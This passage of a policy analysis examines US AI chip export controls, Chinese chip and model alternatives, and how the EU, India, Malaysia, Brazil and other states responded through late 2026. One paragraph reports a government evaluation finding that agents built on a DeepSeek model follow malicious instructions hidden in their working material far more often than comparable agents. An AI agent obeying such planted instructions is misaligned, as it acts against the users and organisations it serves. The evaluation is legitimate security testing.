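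Use of DeepSeek varies widely by region. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, where American companies offer little or no service. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, and estimates like these can miss copies that run on private servers. But the pattern makes sense, since a free model is most attractive where people can't get or can't afford an American one.

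Partners of the United States also use Chinese models. In November 2025, the government-backed programme AI Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen as a base for its Southeast Asian language model, having previously used models from Meta and Google. Singapore signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration a few weeks later. AI Singapore seems to have chosen Qwen more for how well it handled the region's languages than to side with China.

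Rival suppliers can also offer lower prices. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. A ministry that generated 10 billion tokens a month would have paid DeepSeek $4,200 or OpenAI $100,000. But a model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it needs more tokens or more attempts. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a small OpenAI model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

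CAISI also found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were twelve times as likely as comparable American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but it described its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. A government can reduce the risk of such attacks by adding its own safeguards if it has engineers who can build them.

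China gains less political leverage from open models than the United States does from closed ones, because it can't withdraw them after release. It could stop its companies from releasing new ones, and customers would then fall behind over a year or two. China may benefit more later if developers tune their models for Huawei's Ascend chips first, because governments already using those models would find Huawei's hardware easier to adopt.

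### Loans, training and China's proposed AI organisation

China can also offer governments money and training. At a summit with African leaders in September 2024, Xi Jinping promised 360 billion yuan, about $50 billion, over three years in credit, aid and investment. Only a small part was likely to go to AI, but a government could use Chinese credit for the power lines and buildings that a data centre needs. That month, China also published a plan to help developing countries build AI skills, which included ten training workshops by the end of 2025.

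In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, arguing that AI could otherwise become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal had obvious appeal for states that Washington had just ranked in a second tier. The organisation could give them a say in technical standards and more training, but Huawei's production would still limit how many chips they could get.

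Chinese loans can carry political conditions, although Chinese officials often present their help as free of them. *How China Lends* (Gelpern et al., 2021) examined 100 Chinese loan contracts with governments in 24 countries. Every China Development Bank contract in the sample let the bank demand early repayment if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China, which a country would have to do to recognise Taiwan. Many also required the borrower to keep the terms secret. These contracts predate the current AI boom, so Chinese loans for data centres may have different terms.

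China has also shown that it can restrict supply. In October 2025, it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it a month later as part of a truce with Washington, but a careful government would no longer treat Chinese supply as unconditional. In the earlier model, q, the chance that the rival's supply continues, is well below 1.

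### Alternatives from other countries

The French company Mistral is the best-known developer outside the United States and China. In October 2026, it released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). A European ministry can run Large 4 without depending on either country for the model. However, Mistral relies on Nvidia chips, so it does not free states from American control of hardware.

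American open-weight models may reduce the appeal of Chinese ones. Amazon released one, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests. A government that chooses Ergo over DeepSeek stays with American technology but gives the United States little new leverage.

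Several countries are trying to make their own AI chips. The South Korean start-up FuriosaAI designs chips for running models, and TSMC makes them. Japan has put billions of dollars into Rapidus, a new chip manufacturer that uses technology from IBM, and India plans its own processor. These projects could lower costs and give governments more bargaining power with Nvidia. But the United States could still apply its foreign direct product rule to chips from nearly all of them.

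### How Washington tries to limit the alternatives

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. It soon softened this to a warning that their use risked a violation. The legal argument has three steps:

1. Someone designed or made the chips with American software or equipment, so their production or sale to Huawei probably needed a licence.
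2. If nobody obtained that licence, the chips are the product of a violation.
3. American rules forbid anyone who knows of a violation to buy, use, finance or service the item involved.

BIS made it harder for a buyer to claim ignorance by publishing the warning and naming the 910B, 910C and 910D. A Thai company that installed these chips could be fined or added to the Entity List, even if no American took part in the sale.

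The threat is strongest against states that still want American chips. A government that buys mostly from Nvidia and keeps a small Ascend cluster as a backup has a lot to lose if Washington punishes it for the backup, which makes hedging less attractive in the earlier model. A government that has already switched to Huawei has less to lose. The threat could therefore push some hedgers to switch entirely, as an exclusivity clause could.

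China replied that anyone who carried out or helped enforce the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. So a company with business in both countries could face penalties from China for refusing an Ascend chip and from the United States for using one. According to *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), no government had openly defied the US warning by September 2026. That may be because the warning works, or because Huawei has had few chips to offer. It will be easier to tell which explanation is right once Huawei can fill a large foreign order.

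Washington has also tried making a better offer. After Huawei bid in Egypt, the State Department began assembling a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. If other governments notice, they may invite a Huawei bid mainly to get a cheaper American one. A supplier can improve a buyer's terms this way even if it has very little to sell.

The November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies affects these offers indirectly. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the three companies began moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips, rentals and related hardware. Half of 30 billion yuan is a little over $2 billion, which would buy about 100,000 950DTs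 at Epoch AI's assumed price if Tencent spent it all on chips.

This extra demand probably leaves Huawei with even fewer chips to export in 2027. The rule may also slow the supply of new Chinese models. According to the same report, Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next major model, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, warned that its release cycle could stretch from six months to more than a year. In the short term, the rule weakens a recipient state's alternatives in both chips and models. It also gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers billions of dollars that would otherwise have been spent on Nvidia's products.

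### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

Critics argue that the controls speed up the development of the competitor they are supposed to hold back. In Epoch AI's account of how this could happen, Chinese laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips move work to Huawei's Ascend chips and discover where the software is slow or unreliable. Huawei then fixes those problems and designs its next chip with the laboratories' needs in mind, which attracts more customers. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way. Epoch AI thinks this process is still at an early stage in China.

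Supporters reply that China had decided on self-sufficiency long before. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced targets for domestic production in its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China as a whole. (By then, American sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE and on Huawei itself had already made the policy seem more urgent.)

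Beijing has also discouraged purchases when Washington allowed them. In 2025, Chinese regulators pressed companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 soon after the United States agreed to let Nvidia resume sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Beijing was partly responsible for that fall. According to Legis1, Kessler confirmed at a hearing that H200s had begun to reach China by July 2026, so Chinese companies evidently still wanted American chips when both governments let them buy.

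Export controls have different effects, though people making this argument often treat them as one policy. Limiting sales of Nvidia chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while limiting sales of memory and chipmaking machines to China makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. At present, Huawei is limited more by supply than by demand. It raised its prices by 60% because it couldn't meet demand, and it would probably have sold nearly every chip it made even if Nvidia had faced fewer restrictions.

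The sales controls have probably not increased Huawei's chip supply much so far, though they have brought it more money and more feedback from customers. The equipment and memory controls have greatly limited its output. For example, SMIC can't buy the machines that TSMC uses to make its most advanced chips. Without the controls, China would very likely still have pursued its own chips, but its companies would have bought more from Nvidia in the meantime, and Huawei's software might have improved more slowly.

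Huawei's output is also likely to grow, even if it never catches up with Nvidia's. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, expanded Chinese memory production could let Huawei make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be far below Nvidia's output that year, but more than half of what Nvidia is producing in 2026, and enough to supply many foreign governments as well as some of the demand in China. A state that buys American chips now will have to replace them around 2031, and Huawei may be a serious alternative by then.

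## How states have responded

When a government says it is siding with the United States or keeping its options open, it may be speaking mainly to its voters or to American negotiators. Its agreements, bans and spending are better evidence of its position, especially when it is clear whether they came before or after Washington set its conditions.

### What counts as a response

States' most common reaction is to do what an American rule requires and change little else. The earlier definitions of alignment, hedging and switching don't cover this, so the table adds it as "compliance".

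| Response | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The state enforces the American rule, or passes a law that helps enforce it, and otherwise buys as before | A promise to study the rule |
| Alignment | It also keeps Chinese suppliers out or adopts American controls as its own, and pays for no backup | Signing a political declaration |
| Hedging | It keeps buying American but also funds or contracts for a second supplier or a domestic alternative | A speech about sovereignty |
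| Switching | A rival wins most of its new contracts | A trial of Chinese equipment |

A state that merely complies with US conditions can look aligned with the United States for years, but it has no reason to keep complying once Washington drops a rule or a rival offers something better.

National computing centres are the hardest response to classify because they can reduce a state's dependence on American cloud services while increasing its dependence on American chips. A public data centre full of Nvidia chips protects a government against losing its American cloud account, but not against the United States ending chip sales.

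### Europe after the Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, the day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion Rule, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected to its limits on some EU countries. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. A month later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", AI data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

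Nearly all of those chips would probably come from Nvidia. The EU's main attempt at an alternative is DARE, a project to design European processors on an open standard. It began in March 2025 with €240 million, a little over 1% of the gigafactory fund.

In a joint statement on trade with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. This was close to what BIS had wanted from middle-tier governments, but BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule three months earlier. The EU was bargaining for a 15% ceiling on most tariffs. The purchases it promised would have to come from European companies, many of which would have bought the chips anyway.

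Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticised his country's place in the middle tier, and the Polish government lobbied the United States to change it. In February 2025, while Poland was still in that tier, Microsoft promised to spend 2.8 billion zloty (about $700 million) on data centres in the country. The Polish government paid 14.5 million zloty for PLLuM, a family of Polish-language models, several of them adapted from models by Meta and Mistral. Later that year, Poland and the Baltic states proposed a €3 billion AI gigafactory of their own.

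None of this made Poland less dependent on American chips. The country relies on American troops and weapons to deter Russia, so a dispute over chip quotas was never likely to make it buy from Huawei instead.

Swiss officials also sought talks with Washington, though they had less reason to hurry. Their national supercomputer, Alps, already held more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the cap didn't count chips exported before 2025. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion weights, trained on Alps. The research programme behind it began in 2023, so it can't have been a response to the rule, even though it looks like a hedge against American models. By the time Apertus was released, a 39% American tariff on Swiss goods had become a bigger problem for Switzerland.

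### India

India protested less than Europe. In March 2024, ten months before the Diffusion Rule, it approved a national AI programme with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion). By late 2025, the programme had gathered about 38,000 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, for start-ups and universities to rent at subsidised prices. If all of them had been H100s imported under ordinary licences, they would have used about three-quarters of the rule's cap for India through 2027.

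India's government also supports domestic models. It gave the start-up Sarvam access to 4,096 H100 chips, and Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. In January 2025, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would also host open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on its own servers, although the finance ministry told its staff that same week not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office devices.

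India's relations with Washington changed several times in a year:

- In February 2025, the two governments agreed to draw up a plan for American AI infrastructure in India.
- In August, the United States raised its tariff on Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil.
- In February 2026, a framework trade deal cut the tariff to 18%. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, and both sides promised more trade in AI chips.

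India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, in the same month. By then, Google had announced investments of $15 billion in India, Microsoft $17.5 billion and Amazon $35 billion.

By the table's standard, India is aligned in chips and hedging in models, but American conditions on access explain little of this. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020 and later kept Huawei out of its 5G networks, so Chinese chips would be a poor backup for India even if Huawei had plenty to sell.

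### Malaysia

Malaysia has committed more heavily to data centres than most countries its size. Singapore paused approvals for new ones from 2019 to 2022, and developers moved across the strait to Johor, where land is cheaper. AsiaOne puts investment in Malaysian data centres since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa, Malaysia approved another 123.5 billion ringgit (about $31 billion) for data centres and cloud computing, 35% of all the investment it approved.

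Malaysia counts 117 data centres with a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts. That is roughly the peak demand of all of peninsular Malaysia, so operators must have reserved a lot of power for buildings that don't exist yet. Malaysia draws investment from both the United States and China. The United States was the largest foreign investor in those nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit across all industries, while China and Singapore each invested about 38 billion.

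In May 2025, Malaysian deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced that her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend chips on a national scale. A local company, Skyvast, was to install 3,000 of them by 2026 and offer DeepSeek's models. BIS had warned companies about Ascend chips six days earlier. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited the project as proof that China was ready to export its whole AI stack. The next day, Teo's ministry withdrew her remarks about Huawei. The trade ministry then said the project was private and the government had not endorsed it, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

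The episode shows that American disapproval mattered to the Malaysian government, but not that it stopped a sale. Huawei had few chips to export, and the project may never have been firm. Malaysia was also trying to avoid a high American tariff at the time.

On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's government followed with a legally binding rule that required a permit and 30 days' advance notice to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. Days earlier, Bloomberg had reported a draft American rule aimed at Malaysia and Thailand, and President Trump had threatened Malaysia with a 25% tariff from August. Malaysia was complying with the United States, probably with both threats in mind.

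Malaysia's permit rule covered only chips that left the country, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Johor without a permit. BIS targeted this practice in November 2026. Even perfect enforcement of its own law might not have kept Malaysia off the American list.

Malaysia probably didn't enforce the law perfectly. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that on November 13, 2026, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again. If the permit system had worked well, officials should have known about any that left after July 2025.

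In October 2025, Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that held the American tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%. Under the agreement, Malaysia is expected to align with American export controls and stop its companies from undermining them. On paper, this is the strongest alignment by any country on the November list. However, in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that the agreement was meant to limit, removing much of Malaysia's reason to carry it out.

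Malaysia has also made a small, slow hedge against dependence on the United States. In March 2025, it agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, so that local companies could develop their own chips. Any advanced chips those companies designed would still have to be made in a foundry subject to American law.

The government's answer to the November 2026 rule began before BIS published it. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, describes cooperation with both countries on November 13, when bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled. Over the next three weeks:

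- On November 18, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and the limits on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).
- He planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports.
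- After the Megaspeed blacklisting of November 24, the ministry had operators told not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services.
- On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but not on Chinese or other foreign ones.

Anwar's account of those conditions in The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) includes a requirement that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. The November rule concerns advanced chips going into Malaysia and contains no such requirement. He may have been describing a separate demand in the trade talks, or he may have confused the two.

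He objected to any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, and said that any conditions China imposed would be a matter for companies, not the government. In effect, he rejected an exclusivity clause for the country but left individual companies free to accept one. The November rule doesn't forbid Chinese investment, so he can hold this position and still comply with the rule.

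Banks may end up affecting Malaysia's dependence more than its ministers do, because a lender that declines to fund a Chinese-backed data centre changes that dependence without any decision by the government. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the future capacity that operators had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. Both are guesses from people in the industry.

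### Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia

Singapore had acted against diversion well before the November rule. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The government valued the servers at about $390 million. That month, a minister explained that Singapore was not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Prosecutors therefore used Singapore's own fraud law, which let the government help Washington without accepting its rules as binding.

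Singapore's reply to the November rule was similar. Two ministries said the country did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to break other countries' laws, including export controls. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) adds that the ministries were discussing with American authorities how to arrange "trusted access" for Singapore companies. In effect, Singapore accepted the purpose of the rule and asked for an exemption. It has no comparable alternative to American chips, but its national language model, based on Alibaba's Qwen, is a hedge against losing access to American models.

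Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment of these goods," she told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Ang. Thailand has so far shown little beyond this promise to comply, and it also wants Chinese customers. In January 2025, its investment board approved a $3.8 billion data-hosting project by TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese.

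One plausible reason Indonesia was on the list is that Chinese companies could rent advanced chips there. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms company that had arranged for a Shanghai start-up to use them. If each chip matched a B200, their combined total processing performance would be about 83 million, almost seven times the limit that the US Bureau of Industry and Security later set for serving Chinese companies. Renting out the chips was legal at the time.

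Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found server racks without the chips, which suggests they had never been installed there. Despite this useful help, Indonesia ended up on the list in November.

CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reports that the Indonesian government first said it was reviewing the rule. On November 27, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a package of measures in response (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)). Four days later, the United States said it was ready for secure AI export cooperation, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). If that leads to easier licences, Indonesia will have gained through two weeks of talks what it did not get in return for the raid.

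Indonesian officials were already worried about dependence. One complained that other countries were turning technology chokepoints into weapons (Juwita, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*, July 2026). But Indonesia has not yet acted on that worry by making a large purchase from a non-US supplier.

### Brazil

Brazil has done the most to secure a second supplier. On August 20, 2026, President Lula da Silva's government announced 2.5 billion reais (about $450 million) in AI spending. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) lists 1 billion reais for a supercomputer and more than 1.3 billion for advanced computing and chip development.

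Brazil is relying on different countries for two computing projects. Folha's *IA chinesa avança no Brasil com preço da nuvem 40% menor* (2026) reports that Nvidia or Google is expected to supply the main parts of a supercomputer, while Huawei is to lead construction of a 1.28 billion real computing campus in Rio de Janeiro. Lula said the campus was meant to avoid technological dependence on a single country. The next day, he said Brazil would depend on neither China nor the United States for AI.

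The public spending counts as hedging under the table's definition, not as a switch, even though more than half of the money for the two projects would go to the campus. Some of the 1.28 billion reais will pay for buildings and research, and the national research network that will own the campus was still adjusting its memorandum with Huawei in November. Federal bodies also use cloud services from Amazon, Google, Oracle and Microsoft as well as Huawei, according to Capital Digital's *Soberania digital*.

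This hedging also began before Brazil faced any new American restriction, since BIS published its rule almost three months after the August announcement. Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026) reports that the rule names no Brazilian company that diverted chips. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the reason for the rule is a very large data centre under construction for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If so, the rule may do less than BIS hoped, because it exempts the recommender systems that choose videos for TikTok's users.

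In *Batalha da IA coloca Brasil na mira de Trump* (Galão, 2026), the economist Igor Lucena describes the listing as a political penalty, reflecting American anger over Brazil's regulation of big technology companies and its criticism of Washington. He called it possibly one of the harshest sanctions the United States had ever imposed on Brazil, and doubted that Brazil could import the most advanced chips from anywhere else.

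The rule puts the American half of Brazil's plan at risk. The government had postponed choosing a supplier for the supercomputer, a contract worth 959 million reais, from October 8 to November 4 (Queiroz, 2026, *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*). The government may now need a licence for the chips, depending on which ones it picks, although an American company building a data centre nearby would not.

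On November 17, Brazil's government was still assessing the effects of the US chip restrictions (Jornal de Brasília, *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, 2026). By December 3, Serpro, the federal government's computing company, had finished testing Huawei equipment and was negotiating to install it in federal systems (Machado da Costa, *Governo brasileiro negocia uso de chips chineses de inteligência artificial*, 2026). The restrictions can't be the only reason for the tests, which would have taken more than two weeks to organise and finish, but they may make Serpro keener to sign. If it installs Huawei's Ascend chips, Brazil's government will be one of the first to ignore the American warning against using them.

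### The cases side by side

The table covers only chips, as of early December 2026.

| State | American condition | Outside option | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Caps on 17 members, January to May 2025 | Small processor project of its own | Mostly alignment: promised to buy $40 billion of chips and match US security rules |
| Poland | Cap, January to May 2025 | Very weak, for security reasons | Protested, kept buying American |
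| Switzerland | Cap, January to May 2025 | Weak, but already had a large stock of chips | Protested, kept using American chips |
| India | Cap, January to May 2025 | Very weak, because of its conflict with China | Alignment, with long-term plans for its own processor |
| Malaysia | Licences for local companies, November 2026 | Weak; no signed Huawei order by September 2026 | Compliance; rejects limits on Chinese investors |
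| Singapore | Same | Weak | Compliance; seeks "trusted access" |
| Indonesia | Same | Weak | Compliance; in talks with Washington |
| Thailand | Same | Weak | Promised compliance |
| Brazil | Same | Huawei campus and equipment | Hedging, begun before the condition |

None of these states has switched. Four of the cases faced a condition that the United States soon dropped, and five have faced one since November. Of these nine, only Brazil, one of the five, has set aside large sums for a project with Chinese hardware. A case picked at random from the nine would be one of those five 56% of the time, so the table gives almost no statistical support to the idea that conditions cause hedging. Brazil also announced its plan before it faced the condition, which weakens the support further.

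### Surveys and wider counts

Researchers have not yet published a good cross-country test of how conditions on access to AI chips change what governments buy. The closest evidence is about attitudes or infrastructure.

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys officials, academics, businesspeople and others across Southeast Asia every year. In early 2025, it asked 2,023 people which side the region should choose if it had to align with either the United States or China. Overall, 52.3% chose the United States and 47.7% chose China, which had narrowly led the year before. But 72% of Indonesian respondents chose China, as did 71% of Malaysians and 56% of Thais.

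All three governments have since promised or taken steps to comply with the American rule. Elite opinion seems to be a poor guide to what a government will do when its data centres need Nvidia chips. However, the survey question covers issues ranging from trade to the war in Gaza, and the respondents did not have to live with the consequences of their choice.

Researchers at Oxford found that the big cloud companies rent out AI chips in only about 30 countries, and that American and Chinese companies ran over 90% of the data centres involved. Governments in the other 160 or so countries often have no local provider of either nationality, so most of the world hasn't yet faced a choice between American and Chinese providers at home.

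### What else could explain the pattern

Tariffs are the biggest complication in interpreting these responses. Malaysia, India, Switzerland, Brazil and the EU were negotiating over them while deciding what to say about chips. Brazil faced a 50% American tariff on many goods in 2025, largely because of the prosecution of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. The tariff alone could have persuaded President Lula to look for other suppliers.

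Poland and Singapore both host American forces, so they would probably favour American technology even without any rule on chips.

Price may also lead Brazilian agencies to choose Chinese suppliers. According to Folha, storing a terabyte of data in Brazil costs $24 with Tencent, $32.60 with Microsoft, $34.10 with Huawei and $40.50 with Amazon, though the services differ in backup arrangements and extras. Price can therefore explain some of Tencent's growth, but it is a weaker explanation for a government contract with Huawei, which charges more than Microsoft.

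Huawei is short of chips to export, so it is unclear what governments would do if they had a real choice. A state that kept buying from Nvidia may have preferred American supply on American terms, or it may have had no alternative.

BIS says it chose the five states on the November list for their risk of diversion, and that risk is highest where Chinese companies already do a lot of business. If these states later buy more from China than others do, their existing ties to Chinese companies could explain both the purchases and the listing.

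States have had very little time to respond. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule after four months, and the November rule is less than three weeks old. By comparison, the European enrichment company Urenco took six years to deliver its first fuel. A state that decided in November 2026 to build an alternative to Nvidia might have set aside money by now, but it would have nothing else to show.

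### Do conditions attract or repel?

Supporters of the Diffusion Rule, such as Heim at RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation, saw access to chips as leverage that could draw foreign companies into the American system. Microsoft's Brad Smith, Oracle's Ken Glueck and Harithas at CSIS expected caps to push countries towards China or a third way. Inside the Trump administration, Sacks similarly argued that countries the United States refused to supply would go to Huawei.

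Among these cases, Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 is the best evidence for attraction, since the government introduced it under the threat of an American rule. The EU's promise to match American security rules is weaker evidence, because the EU no longer faced any cap on chips when it made the promise.

The mass departure that some feared conditions would cause hasn't happened, although Brazil's negotiations with Huawei and Malaysian prime minister Anwar Ibrahim's refusal to restrict Chinese investors are some evidence that conditions repel states. In Poland and Switzerland, the caps seem to have affected only the tone of a few press conferences, and both countries kept working with Nvidia after the caps ended.

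The alternatives available to a state predict its response better than the harshness of the conditions does. In chips, where China has little to sell, eight of the nine cases still rely almost entirely on American supply, whether or not they face conditions. In models, where anyone can use Chinese ones for free, Singapore adopted a Chinese model while signing an American-led declaration, and India offered to host another. Washington attached no conditions to Singapore's use of American open models, so conditions can't have led Singapore to choose a Chinese one.

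The cases do support a narrower criticism, that states may gain little by cooperating. In the model of an offer, a state complies if doing so makes supply sufficiently more likely. Malaysia passed a permit law, Singapore charged suspected smugglers and joined Pax Silica, and Indonesia raided a suspect company for the FBI. All three still went on the November list, while India, which did less to police chips for Washington, needs no licence. A government comparing these cases could reasonably conclude that its treatment depends more on how many Chinese customers it has than on how much it cooperates.

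BIS could still prove that wrong. Its first licence decisions for Malaysian and Singaporean companies should show whether a record of enforcement helps, and Indonesia's talks may produce terms that other states can ask for. The outcome in Brazil will depend on whether Washington licenses the chips for the supercomputer before Serpro signs with Huawei.
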